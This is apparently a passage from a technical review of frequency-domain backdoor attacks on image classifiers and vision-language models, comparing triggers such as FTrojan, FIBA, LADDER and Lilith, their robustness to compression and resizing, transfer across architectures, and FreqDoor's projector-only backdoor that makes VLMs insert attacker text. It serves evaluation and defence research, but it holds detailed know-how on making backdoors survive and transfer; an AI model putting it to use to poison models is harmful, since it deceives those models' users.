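| 0.2 | 0.2 | 85.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 99.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.22 |

The chosen mismatch beats matched weights of 0.6 by only 0.76 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. Its main benefit is that the trigger in the poisoned training images can be fainter. With a training weight of 0.2, tripling the test weight added 2.3 points, but Yang and colleagues' clean-label checkerboard attack gained 58 points from a stronger test trigger. A strong test trigger can compensate for a faint training trigger only if the network has learned the pattern well enough.

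DUBA's text contradicts its printed formula, and these figures support the text. If the formula were right, 0.2 in both phases should have been the strongest setting in the table, but it had the lowest ASR.

Training data can narrow the range of triggers that activate a backdoor as well as widen it. Zhu, Tang and colleagues found in *Gradient Shaping* that ordinary backdoors often respond to many variations of their trigger, and that choosing different poisoned data can narrow this range while keeping the original trigger effective. FIBA's counterexamples similarly narrowed the range by making the network ignore the amplitudes of other photographs.

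### One training trigger and many unseen ones

The trigger shifts in these experiments are mostly simple changes to a known pattern. *Lilith* (2026) describes an attack designed to make a family of different triggers work after the network has trained on only one. The attacker can poison part of the training data but doesn't know the victim's network, so they prepare the triggers on a surrogate, a separate network with separate data.

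The explanation depends on the network's internal representation of an image, which is the list of numbers that its feature layers pass to the final classifier. Images with the training trigger should form a compact cluster of representations, well inside the region that the classifier assigns to the target class. An unseen trigger works if it sends images close enough to that cluster. Five quantities make "close enough" precise:

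- $\mu$ is the centre of the cluster, the average representation of images with the training trigger.
- $a$ is the distance from $\mu$ to the corresponding centre for the unseen trigger.
- $r$ is the radius of a ball around the unseen trigger's centre that contains a share $1-\delta$ of its images.
- $\gamma$ is the margin at $\mu$, meaning the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
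- $L$ is the most that any class score can change per unit of distance in the region concerned.

The central theorem guarantees that the unseen trigger works on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images if

$$a+r<\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

An image within the ball is at most $a+r$ from $\mu$. Over that distance, the target class's score can fall by at most $L(a+r)$ and the best competing score can rise by at most the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most $2L(a+r)$. If this bound is less than $\gamma$, the target class still has the highest score.

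Suppose $\gamma=12$ and $L=1.5$, so the limit is $12/3=4$. An unseen trigger with $a=1$ and $r=2.5$ for 99% of its images has a total of 3.5, so its ASR must be at least 99%. A trigger with $a=3$ and the same $r$ has a total of 5.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. It may still work perfectly, for example if its images lie further from the boundary than $\mu$ does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem can't identify triggers that will fail.

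A related result covers triggers made by changing the training trigger's parameters by at most $\eta$. If each such change moves an image's representation by at most $C\eta$, the paper's condition is $r_A+3C\eta<\gamma/2L$, where $r_A$ is the radius of the training trigger's cluster. The weaker condition $r_A+C\eta<\gamma/2L$ is enough, because any image within $r_A$ of $\mu$ before the change is within $r_A+C\eta$ of it afterwards.

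These conditions are mostly a way of thinking about the problem, because the researchers didn't estimate $L$ or check the inequality on the networks they attacked. They also had to assume that distances in the surrogate are a good guide to distances in the victim. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from how well the triggers worked.

### How well the unseen triggers worked

The researchers first optimised the training trigger to produce a compact cluster far inside the surrogate's target region. They then made variants by adding limited offsets to the trigger's parameters within a chosen subspace, a restricted set of directions in which the trigger may vary. The paper calls the random offsets "Fourier offsets", so the subspace probably consists of wave patterns. The main comparison used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned.

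| Test trigger | ASR (%) | Standard deviation | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5 | 0.0 | – |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Random variants, filtered by representation | 93.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Evenly spread variants | 91.4 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Random variants, unfiltered | 75.0 | 9.9 | 24.5 |
| Variants outside the subspace | 10.1 | 0.1 | 89.4 |

The filtering result is the best evidence for the representation account. When the researchers kept only random variants whose representations in the surrogate stayed close to the training trigger's, the attack success rate in a different network rose from 75.0% to 93.5%. The generator added less than four points to this, so the attack doesn't depend much on how the attacker produces the variants.

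The evenly spread variants complicate this. They came from a Sobol sequence, a standard method for covering a space evenly. If the researchers didn't filter them, their average ASR should have been about the same as that of the unfiltered random variants, since both sample the same subspace. Instead, it was 16 points higher. The paper's table lists only "bounded sampling" for them, but a sentence in the text could mean that they were filtered too. If they weren't, the random variants may have used larger offsets, and some of the benefit credited to filtering could come from discarding the variants with the largest offsets.

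The 10.1% ASR outside the subspace again seems to include target-class images from the ten-class test, although the paper's definition excludes them. If so, the true ASR outside the subspace is about 0.1%, and the ASR for unfiltered random variants is about 72%.

Calling the variants "unseen" also needs some qualification, because each one starts from the parameters of the training trigger. If the pattern depends roughly linearly on those parameters, each variant is the training pattern plus an added component. If that component is uncorrelated with the training pattern and has half its norm, the variant's correlation with the training pattern is $1/\sqrt{1+0.5^2}\approx0.89$, so a network that had memorised only the training pattern would probably still respond. According to the theory, similarity in pixels isn't required, but the comparison doesn't test this. A better test would remove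 the training pattern from each variant, restore the variant's original energy and measure ASR again.

The paper also does not report the ASR of these triggers on a clean network, which optimised patterns can also mislead. The triggers are fairly strong. Their average PSNR is 24.8 dB, against 40.9 dB for FTrojan on CIFAR-10, so they have about 40 times the energy per pixel. The breadth of this backdoor may not carry over to a much fainter trigger.

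The gaps were small in other comparisons too, at most 5.4 points between the training trigger and the generated variants across 75 combinations of dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. Most of the older attacks in the paper lost more of their ASR under a trigger shift. That comparison appears only as a graph and leaves out FTrojan. It is also uneven, because the older attacks' designers never tried to make their triggers broad. The results show that an attacker can design a backdoor with a small generalisation gap, but not that ordinary frequency triggers have one.

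### A matching spectrum or a matching representation

According to Rao and colleagues, a CNN memorises how a trigger's changes are distributed over frequencies. This account and the representation account lead to different predictions for a trigger that has the same spectrum as the training trigger but produces a different representation. The trigger should work if Rao and colleagues are right, but should usually fail if success depends on closeness in representation, although the theorem alone doesn't imply this failure. The predictions are reversed for a trigger with a different spectrum and a matching representation.

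The representation account is easier to support because the final classifier receives only the representation, so two images with nearly the same representation must get nearly the same scores. This holds for any network, with or without a backdoor, and doesn't tell us which pixel patterns produce similar representations. Spectral memory would answer that question from the trigger alone, which makes it more useful if right and easier to refute if wrong. *Lilith*'s filtering is informative because representations in one network predicted success in another.

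Several of the trigger shifts described above have known effects on the spectrum, so they provide a partial test.

| Change to a patch | Effect on the trigger's spectrum | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored with its carrier | DCT magnitudes stay the same; some signs reverse | 100 | 1.1 |
| Moved by two or three pixels | Fourier amplitudes stay nearly the same; phases change | 100 | Below 50 |
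| Opacity lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | Every coefficient halves | 100 | 46.5 |
| Opacity raised from 0.3 to 1.0 | Every coefficient grows by the same factor | 98.7 | 100 |
| Width increased from 8 to 12 pixels | Energy moves to lower frequencies | 99.8 | 37.2 |

The mirrored patch almost never worked, even though its DCT magnitudes exactly match those of the training trigger. So the network can't have memorised DCT magnitudes alone, at least for this backdoor. The moved patch is weaker evidence that the network didn't memorise Fourier amplitudes alone. The spectral-memory thesis can explain both results if the network also memorises signs or phases, but then, as noted earlier, the thesis adds very little. The table doesn't test the representation account, because neither study measured how far each altered trigger moved the representation.

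A direct comparison is feasible on a network with an FTrojan backdoor. In ResNet-18, the final classifier is linear, so there is no need to estimate $L$. If $w_j$ is the list of weights for class $j$, $s_j(\mu)$ is that class's score at the centre of the training trigger's cluster, and $t$ is the target class, the distance from the centre to the nearest class boundary is

$$R=\min_{j\neq t}\frac{s_t(\mu)-s_j(\mu)}{\lVert w_t-w_j\rVert}$$

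The evaluator could then proceed as follows:

1. Train two networks on the same poisoned data from different random starting points, and calculate $\mu$ and $R$ in one of them.
2. Make one set of triggers with FTrojan's Fourier amplitudes and scrambled phases, and another set with the same energy at different frequencies.
3. In the first network, record the share of images that each trigger places within $R$ of $\mu$.
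4. In the second network, measure each trigger's ASR.

Using two networks keeps the prediction separate from the result, because within a single network any image closer than $R$ to the centre always gets the target label. If ASR follows the amplitudes even when the representations are far from $\mu$, the result favours spectral memory. If ASR follows the representations whatever the amplitudes, spectral memory is wrong for this network. If the amplitudes and representations change together, the spectrum could simply be what the representation captures about this trigger. Finding triggers for the second set that land near $\mu$ may require a search, and the evaluator should test any such triggers on a clean network before counting them as evidence about the backdoor.

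## Testing after compression, filtering and resizing

Software routinely compresses, smooths and resizes images when people store, share or prepare them. An evaluator can process the test images, the training images or both in this way, and each choice measures something different.

| | Unprocessed test images | Processed test images |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprocessed training images** | The ordinary ASR | Whether a trigger the network has already learned still works |
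| **Processed training images** | Whether the network learned anything from what was left of the trigger | Whether the attack works when all images go through the same processing |

The bottom left combination is easy to overlook. A network that learned a faint remnant of the trigger may ignore processed test images but respond to the original trigger at full strength.

### Resizing FTrojan's trigger

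FTrojan changes the coefficients at (15,15) and (31,31) in each 32×32 block. A cosine with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the 32 pixels, so its frequency in each direction is

$$f=\frac{k}{2\times32}=\frac{k}{64}\ \text{cycles per pixel}$$

Index 15 corresponds to 0.234 cycles per pixel and index 31 to 0.484. A pixel grid can't show more than 0.5 cycles per pixel, because a cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. The (31,31) checkerboard is close to that limit.

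| Image size | (15,15) pattern, cycles per pixel | (31,31) pattern, cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Original | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| Halved | 0.469 | 0.969, above the limit |

Doubling the image's width and height gives the (31,31) pattern almost the same frequency that the (15,15) pattern had in training. A network that accepts larger images might therefore respond to the wrong half of the trigger.

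Halving the image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels leaves 55% of the (15,15) pattern's amplitude and almost none of the checkerboard's. If the software instead discards every second row and column, the checkerboard becomes a pattern with $1-0.969=0.031$ cycles per pixel, which appears as a gradual change of colour across the picture. Test reports should therefore state the resizing method as well as the size.

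Some pipelines shrink an image and later enlarge it. If the software enlarges by repeating pixels, the (15,15) pattern loses height a second time and ends at about 30% of its original height, equivalent to a strength of 9 instead of 30. The previous section estimated that a backdoor trained at 30 should start to fail between 15 and 20, so shrinking and enlarging the image this way should usually defeat it.

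### A prediction for JPEG

JPEG uses the same type of DCT as most of these attacks, as Zeng and colleagues note, but applies it to 8×8 blocks and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Before applying the DCT, most JPEG software separates brightness from colour and halves the width and height of the colour channels. FTrojan's trigger is entirely in the colour channels, so the figures for a halved image apply. Halving should remove the (31,31) pattern and reduce the (15,15) pattern, which is just below the frequency limit, to 55% of its amplitude.

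Rounding should then remove most of the remaining pattern. In the reduced colour channels of a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern adds no more than about 3 to any coefficient in an 8×8 block. At quality 90, the usual step for fine colour detail is 20, so a coefficient below 10 rounds to zero. The trigger should therefore vanish wherever the image has little fine colour detail, and elsewhere it can only occasionally change how a coefficient is rounded.

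This prediction comes from arithmetic, but the available measurement is consistent with it. Qiao and colleagues trained a network on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images and then compressed only the test images. At quality 90, FTrojan's ASR fell from 99.8% to 9.4%, while BA fell only from 92.5% to 89.2%. The result doesn't separate the effect of the colour reduction from that of the rounding. Saving the images at quality 100, with and without reduced colour resolution, would separate them, because the rounding steps are then only 1.

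Yang and colleagues' one-pixel checkerboard is a brightness pattern, so JPEG's colour reduction does not affect it. Even so, JPEG at qualities from 50 to 85 kept its ASR below 1% on CIFAR-10, however strong they made the trigger at test time. Rounding is the more likely cause. A version with larger squares still worked under milder compression, and it was much more effective than the one-pixel version when they set the high-frequency DCT coefficients to zero.

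### Processing only the test images

Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare their low-frequency attack, LADDER, with earlier attacks after eight kinds of processing. The filters included the Wiener filter, which smooths flat areas more than detailed ones. Each cell gives BA followed by ASR, in per cent.

| Processing | FTrojan | FIBA | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 / 99.8 | 91.1 / 97.6 | 92.8 / 99.95 |
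| Gaussian filter, 3×3 | 67.8 / 6.5 | 62.0 / 94.5 | 66.4 / 95.2 |
| Gaussian filter, 5×5 | 45.0 / 3.3 | 46.0 / 93.7 | 61.2 / 94.3 |
| Wiener filter, 3×3 | 69.1 / 10.5 | 58.7 / 95.2 | 67.1 / 94.8 |
| Wiener filter, 5×5 | 49.2 / 5.3 | 37.7 / 94.8 | 47.2 / 92.7 |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 82.9 / 74.8 | 71.4 / 44.2 | 80.4 / 91.9 |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 79.2 / 75.5 | 70.4 / 38.7 | 77.2 / 83.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.2 / 9.4 | 67.1 / 82.2 | 91.7 / 89.9 |
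| JPEG, quality 50 | 79.7 / 8.6 | 70.4 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 79.8 |

The Gaussian results follow from the frequencies. A common 3×3 Gaussian filter weights neighbouring pixels by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each direction, which multiplies a wave's height by

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi f)$$

per direction. For the (15,15) pattern, both directions together leave 30%, and for the (31,31) pattern they leave practically nothing. A pattern at (5,5), well inside the region that LADDER searches, keeps 89%.

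FIBA also changes low frequencies, and it survived smoothing just as well. But a brightness increase of only 10% cut its ASR by more than half. This fits the earlier suspicion that a FIBA network partly responds to a shift in average colour, since changing the brightness also shifts that average. FIBA's JPEG results are less reliable, because its figures for quality 50 are identical to those for the larger brightness change, and its BA at quality 90 is more than 20 points below that of the other two attacks.

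The paper describes LADDER's average of 90.23% after processing as 50.09% higher than the average for state-of-the-art attacks. The difference is in percentage points, and three of the ten attacks in the comparison are versions of LADDER restricted to other frequencies or searched over the whole spectrum. The lead over the seven attacks from other papers is about 37 points, and the best three of those averaged 73% to 74%. (FTrojan's average is 24.2%, not the printed 32.6%, which again includes the unprocessed images.)

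These experiments did not measure how often the networks assign blurred images without a trigger to the target class. Blurring cut the LADDER network's BA to 66.4% or lower, so some of its high ASR could come from assigning blurred images to the target class by default. However, the FTrojan network assigned only 3% to 7% of blurred images containing its trigger to the same target class, so not every network defaults to that class.

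The FTrojan results in this table shouldn't count as independent confirmation of those from Qiao and colleagues, because the figures for the Gaussian filter, the Wiener filter and JPEG are the same in both.

*Lilith* also tests its family of varied triggers under JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, resizing, mirroring, partial covering, and changes of brightness and contrast, all applied at test time. The paper reports that ASR stays high and clean accuracy changes little, but it shows the results only as a graph. The researchers see this as evidence that the backdoor doesn't depend on exact pixels. A simpler explanation may be that the triggers are stronger, since they have about 40 times FTrojan's energy per pixel. Testing an FTrojan trigger of equal energy under the same changes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

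### Processing the training images too

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan by filtering the images before training the network on them. They used Gaussian and Wiener filters, as well as BM3D, which removes noise by averaging similar patches of an image.

| Filter on training images | GTSRB BA (%) | GTSRB ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 BA (%) | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 90.8 | 8.5 | 69.7 | 26.4 |
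| Gaussian, 5×5 | 89.2 | 6.4 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 92.9 | 3.5 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 89.8 | 3.1 | 61.0 | 5.8 |
| BM3D, weaker | 92.3 | 4.4 | 82.3 | 15.8 |
| BM3D, stronger | 91.5 | 10.8 | 81.4 | 19.3 |

Without filtering, a clean network's BA was 97.2% on GTSRB and 87.1% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone using these filters has to trade accuracy for protection. However, they don't say whether they also filtered the test images. If they didn't, the network was trained on blurred images and tested on sharp ones, which would lower BA even without any real loss of information. The 69.7% on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously close to the 67.8% that Qiao and colleagues measured with the opposite mismatch, sharp training images and blurred test images. Filtering both sets would give a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to filtering.

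Unfiltered test images would also explain why the ASR with the 3×3 Gaussian filter was 26.4% here but only 6.5% in the test-time experiment. The network would have been trained on a weakened trigger and tested on the full-strength one.

Qiao and colleagues also list BM3D results for test images. Their two ASRs for FTrojan match these CIFAR-10 figures to two decimal places, and their two accuracies are exactly 5 points higher, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the two sets of results as independent measurements of BM3D's effect at test time.

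The broadest compression experiments are in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*. The researchers added triggers to 64×64 images, compressed both clean and poisoned images before training, and tested on compressed images. They included BppAttack, whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels. The table shows BA followed by ASR, in per cent, for ResNet-18 with JPEG.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
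|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 / – | 98.3 / – | 75.3 / – |
| FTrojan | 91.0 / 10.8 | 95.2 / 30.0 | 74.3 / 30.2 |
| WaNet | 80.6 / 73.3 | 94.9 / 72.0 | 75.0 / 77.3 |
| BppAttack | 85.3 / 43.9 | 90.6 / 43.2 | 75.3 / 30.9 |

The 24.8% average ASR quoted earlier for FTrojan after compression combines one partial success with two probable failures. On CIFAR-10, its ASR of 10.8% is close to the 10% floor that results from counting target-class images. On CelebA, 30.2% is close to the floor of about 28% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, so there may be no backdoor there either. On GTSRB, a control without the trigger gave only 0.4%, so the network did learn part of the backdoor.

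FTrojan also fails on CIFAR-10 with codecs other than JPEG. Its attack success rate on ResNet-18 stayed between 11.9% and 13.1% with two other conventional codecs and three learned ones, which compress images using neural networks.

WaNet was more robust, but it lowered ResNet-18's BA on CIFAR-10 by 11 points. Other architectures show the same trade-off between ASR and BA. MobileNetV2 lost only about 1 point of BA, but its ASR was 17.4%. Compression may make warped and ordinary images hard to tell apart, so that a network can learn the trigger only by also misclassifying some clean images as the target class.

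After compression with one of the learned codecs, two clean-label attacks had ASRs of 10.0% and 17.3% on GTSRB. Two attacks that use compression artefacts as their trigger had ASRs of 23.2% and 27.1% on CIFAR-10. Compressing every image gives the clean ones similar artefacts, which makes these triggers much less distinctive.

The paper's graphs show ASR falling as compression gets stronger. ASR also falls when the researchers use a Fourier transform to remove high frequencies from triggered test images, which supports their explanation that compression destroys the fine detail these triggers depend on. In one version of FTrojan, tested on GTSRB, the attacker controlled the first compression and made it preserve the trigger. ASR was 89.3% before any further JPEG compression, 25.6% after further compression at quality 90, 17.9% at quality 75 and 10.8% at quality 50.

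Attackers can also design triggers to survive compression. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), three such triggers had attack success rates of 81.8% to 99.7% on CIFAR-10 after JPEG compression. However, a trigger that survives one codec may not survive another. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, a trigger tuned to one learned codec had an attack success rate of 67.5% with that codec and 11.1% with a different one.

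### Photographing triggered images

Photographing a printed or displayed image subjects it to blur, noise, resizing, colour changes and often JPEG compression. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) argues that fixed triggers work far less well under these conditions because photographing them causes a trigger shift. *FIGhost* (2025), which describes a traffic-sign attack using fluorescent ink, makes a similar point about digital triggers in general.

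No published study appears to have tested photographs of images carrying a fixed frequency trigger such as FTrojan's, or an amplitude trigger such as FIBA's. In the closest test, Nguyen and Tran photographed WaNet images on a screen, but WaNet's trigger is a smooth warp, which moves large shapes that a camera records easily. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports a much larger experiment that used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven physical objects as triggers. Those objects were visible, so the results are weak evidence about faint patterns.

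Misalignment alone would make it hard for FTrojan's trigger to survive being photographed. If the final image is shifted horizontally by half a pixel, which is 0.2% of the width of a 224×224 image, the correlation with the original falls to about 0.74 for the (15,15) pattern and about 0.05 for the (31,31) pattern, an average of 0.40. FIBA should tolerate misalignment better because a small shift hardly changes its low frequencies, but its sensitivity to brightness suggests that the camera's exposure could defeat it.

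To test this, an evaluator would photograph each image with and without its trigger, using the same camera position and fixed exposure.

### Order of tests and reading the results

Cheap tests should come first, because they often explain the results of expensive ones:

1. Rule out rounding by checking that ASR and BA stay the same after a lossless save and reload.
2. Process clean and triggered copies of the same carriers, subtract one from the other, and measure how much of the trigger remains at its original frequencies. For JPEG, average the differences over several hundred carriers. This needs no network.
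3. Process only the test images, with one operation at a time, from mild to severe.
4. Process the training images, train new clean and backdoored networks, and test both on processed and unprocessed images.
5. Combine operations in the order in which a real pipeline would apply them, and photograph images last.

The evaluator should consider ASR and BA together at each step. The table's examples come from the CIFAR-10 tests in which only the test images were processed.

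| BA after processing | ASR after processing | Likely meaning | Example (BA / ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unchanged | Low | The processing destroyed the trigger | FTrojan, JPEG at quality 90: 89.2 / 9.4 |
| Nearly unchanged | High | The trigger survived | LADDER, JPEG at quality 90: 91.7 / 89.9 |
| Much lower | Low | The processing damaged the classifier, and may or may not have destroyed the trigger | FTrojan, 5×5 Gaussian filter: 45.0 / 3.3 |
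| Much lower | High | The trigger survived, or the damaged classifier favours the target class | FIBA, 5×5 Wiener filter: 37.7 / 94.8 |

When BA is much lower after processing, one can count how many images switch to the target class when the trigger is added, as with unfamiliar carriers. This count should include only non-target images that the network still classifies correctly when they are processed without the trigger. If few images qualify, the processing is too severe for the test to show much about the trigger.

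## Repeating the attack on other models and kinds of data

When researchers repeat an attack on another model, they train a new backdoor each time. Their results therefore show whether the method is reliable, but they don't show whether one network's trigger would work in another.

### Six convolutional networks

Hammoud and Ghanem ran their attack, which chooses its frequencies from a map of a clean network's sensitivity, on six CNNs at several poisoning rates. The ResNets and WideResNet34 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. DenseNet121 passes each layer's output to many later layers, while VGG19 is a plain stack of layers. A 32×32 image has 1,024 Fourier frequencies, and the second column shows how many of them each CIFAR-10 trigger changed.

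| Network | Frequencies changed | CIFAR-10 ASR (%), 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | ImageNet ASR (%), 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 100 | 1.5 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| ResNet34 | 100 | 0.8 | 66.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 84.7 |
| ResNet50 | 120 | 53.6 | 87.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| WideResNet34 | 150 | 84.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | – |
| DenseNet121 | 170 | 87.0 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 95.3 |
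| VGG19 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 99.4 | 92.0 |

Poisoning 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 images, gave an attack success rate of 86.98% on DenseNet121 but only 0.44% on VGG19. With 1% poisoned, the rate exceeded 91% on all six networks.

A result from one network at one poisoning rate can therefore mislead in either direction. At 0.1%, testing only VGG19 would suggest that the attack fails, while testing only DenseNet121 would suggest that 50 images are enough. At 1%, the two networks no longer differ. Reporting the poisoning rate at which ASR passes 50% is more informative. This rate is at or below 0.1% for DenseNet121 and between 0.4% and 1% for VGG19, so VGG19 needed more than four times as many poisoned images.

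Small differences in the table mean little. Many of the CIFAR-10 figures are exact multiples of 1/455, so Hammoud and Ghanem probably measured them on about 455 triggered images, perhaps one batch of 512 with the target class removed. At an ASR of 90%, a sample of that size has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and retraining the network could change the result by more than that.

Hammoud and Ghanem attribute VGG19's resistance to its lack of skip connections. They argue that a plain stack of layers dilutes a faint trigger, while skip connections preserve it. Their own ImageNet results don't fit this explanation well. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack had an ASR of 92.0% on VGG19 but 0.2% on ResNet18, which has skip connections.

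The triggers also differed between networks, because each was built from that network's sensitivity map. On CIFAR-10, the three networks with high ASRs with 0.1% of the data poisoned were the three whose triggers changed the most frequencies, and among them, ASR rose with the number of frequencies changed. But the number of frequencies can't fully explain the differences in ASR. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, VGG19's trigger changed 200 frequencies, as many as any other network's, yet its ASR was only 0.4% even with 1% of the data poisoned.

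Much of VGG19's apparent resistance at a poisoning rate of 0.4% depended on one choice of trigger values. In other experiments in the same paper, Hammoud and Ghanem wrote the same value into all the chosen coefficients and all three colour channels, and VGG19's ASR at that rate rose from 1.6% to 66.4%. With random values it was 56.7%.

The researchers also poisoned ResNet18's training data with triggers designed for other networks. At a rate of 0.1%, ASR was 50.8% with VGG19's trigger, 35.8% with ResNet34's and 2.9% with WideResNet34's. ResNet18's own trigger had reached only 1.5% at that rate, which counts against the idea that an attacker should tailor the frequencies to the victim model. ResNet18 evidently learned VGG19's trigger from 50 images, although VGG19 itself had not. The comparison isn't exact, because the clean ResNet18 in this experiment was slightly less accurate than the one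 in the main table, so the training settings may have differed.

When 0.4% of the training images were poisoned, all three triggers designed on other networks had attack success rates above 93%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could therefore design the trigger on a different network, provided they can poison a few hundred images.

FTrojan and FIBA also work on VGG19 at more usual poisoning rates. In Hammoud and Ghanem's CIFAR-10 tests with 3%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, FTrojan's ASR was always above 99%, and FIBA's rose from 90.1% to 95.9%. The ASR of WaNet, the warping attack, rose from 32.9% with 3% of the data poisoned to 88.2% with 5%.

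Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, also argue that skip connections help to preserve triggers. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The attack uses fractal triggers, whose patterns repeat at several scales and so spread energy over many frequencies. To predict which networks will retain them, Wang and colleagues add up how strongly each layer responds to a change $\delta$ in the input:

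$$\mathrm{SRS}(f,\delta)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\left\lVert\frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $f^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is its weight. The compatibility coefficient is the score for a fractal trigger divided by the score for an ordinary one, and they report that it correlates strongly with ASR. But they give larger weights to layers with skip or dense connections because they say these influence the prediction more. What the score is supposed to test is therefore partly built into it, although some of this cancels in the ratio.

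A cleaner experiment would use one fixed trigger, such as FTrojan's, on two networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections. Training each network several times at each poisoning rate would show whether the difference exceeds the variation between runs.

### Networks without convolution

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same matrix $E$. The result is a list of numbers called a token. Later layers compare and combine the tokens. If a trigger adds a fixed pattern $p$ to a patch $x$, the token becomes

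$$E(x+p)=Ex+Ep$$

The added part, $Ep$, is the same whatever the image shows, so later layers can learn to respond to it. On a 224×224 image with 16-pixel patches, each of FTrojan's 32×32 blocks covers exactly four patches, so only four versions of $Ep$ occur. Multiplying every patch by $E$ is a convolution with a stride of one patch, but the later layers don't have to be convolutional. So in principle, a network can learn a fixed frequency pattern without a stack of convolutional layers.

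Rao and colleagues tested the attack that moves a target-class image's low frequencies into the carrier's high ones on ViT-Base, a medium-sized transformer. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ASR was 100% and BA was 98.6%. Keeping only the high-frequency part of a BadNets patch raised its ASR from 93.8% to 99.1%. They present their theory as an account of CNNs, but the attacks they base on it don't require a CNN.

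The frequencies this transformer received are less clear. Rao and colleagues give its patch size as 14×14, which doesn't divide a 32×32 image evenly, so they probably enlarged the images, most likely to the usual 224×224. They don't say whether they added the trigger before or after any resizing. If they added it before, a sevenfold enlargement would have reduced its frequencies from 0.25–0.5 cycles per pixel to about 0.04–0.07. The transformer would then have learned a fairly smooth pattern, and the result would not show that it can learn high-frequency ones.

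Tajalli and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about how detectable different attacks are, got more mixed results on CIFAR-10. The table compares their BadNets and WaNet figures, given earlier, with those for two other attacks. None of the four is a frequency-domain attack, but the comparison is useful because some of the triggers add or stamp a fixed pattern and others change each image differently.

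| Attack | ResNet18 ASR (%) | VGG16 ASR (%) | ViT-Small ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |

BadNets and Blend use a fixed pattern, and both succeeded everywhere. WaNet bends the image and BppAttack reduces its colour levels, so neither adds a constant $Ep$ to the tokens, which may be why they failed on the transformer. If so, a transformer should learn FTrojan more easily than FIBA, whose added waves depend on the carrier's phase.

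These networks differ in more than convolution, however. BppAttack had already lost 40 points on VGG16, which is a CNN. The clean transformer was only 80.6% accurate, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18 and 98.6% for Rao and colleagues' backdoored transformer, which had probably been pretrained on a much larger dataset. A better-trained transformer might have learned WaNet's trigger too.

The architecture may also affect how sensitive a backdoor is to the position of its trigger. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a small visible trigger in one place, then moved the trigger without retraining. In CNNs, ASR depended on the position. In transformers, a trigger the size of one patch also worked in neighbouring patches, especially if it was strong. But the CNN was small and trained on CIFAR-10, while the transformer was large, pretrained and adapted using ImageNet,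 so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

Moving a trigger by a whole patch is also an easy change for a transformer, because the same $Ep$ appears in a different token. A one-pixel shift would change $Ep$ itself, and would be the more informative test for FTrojan, which already covers every patch.

### Vision-language models

Prodhan and colleagues used FreqDoor to attack vision-language models made up of an image encoder, a language model that generates the text, and a projector that translates between the two. The attacker knows the whole model and controls its training, but changes only the projector.

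The trigger mixes amplitudes as FIBA does, with a weight of 15%. In 40% of the training pairs, the picture carries the trigger and the attacker's text appears inside an otherwise normal answer. Two terms in the loss train the model to give the normal answer for clean pictures and the altered one for triggered pictures, and a third keeps the predicted words close in meaning to the intended ones. The question or instruction that accompanies the picture never changes.

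Flickr8k and COCO test captions, while VQAv2 and OK-VQA test answers to questions about pictures. The table gives ASR in per cent.

| Model | Flickr8k | COCO | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA | 98.4 | 54.5 | 79.6 | 89.6 |

Training did not change the image encoder, so an ordinary encoder must already pass on enough information about the amplitude change for the projector to use. The backdoor is only a learned link between that information and the attacker's text. FreqDoor is therefore good evidence that amplitude triggers don't depend on poisoning the layers that first process the image.

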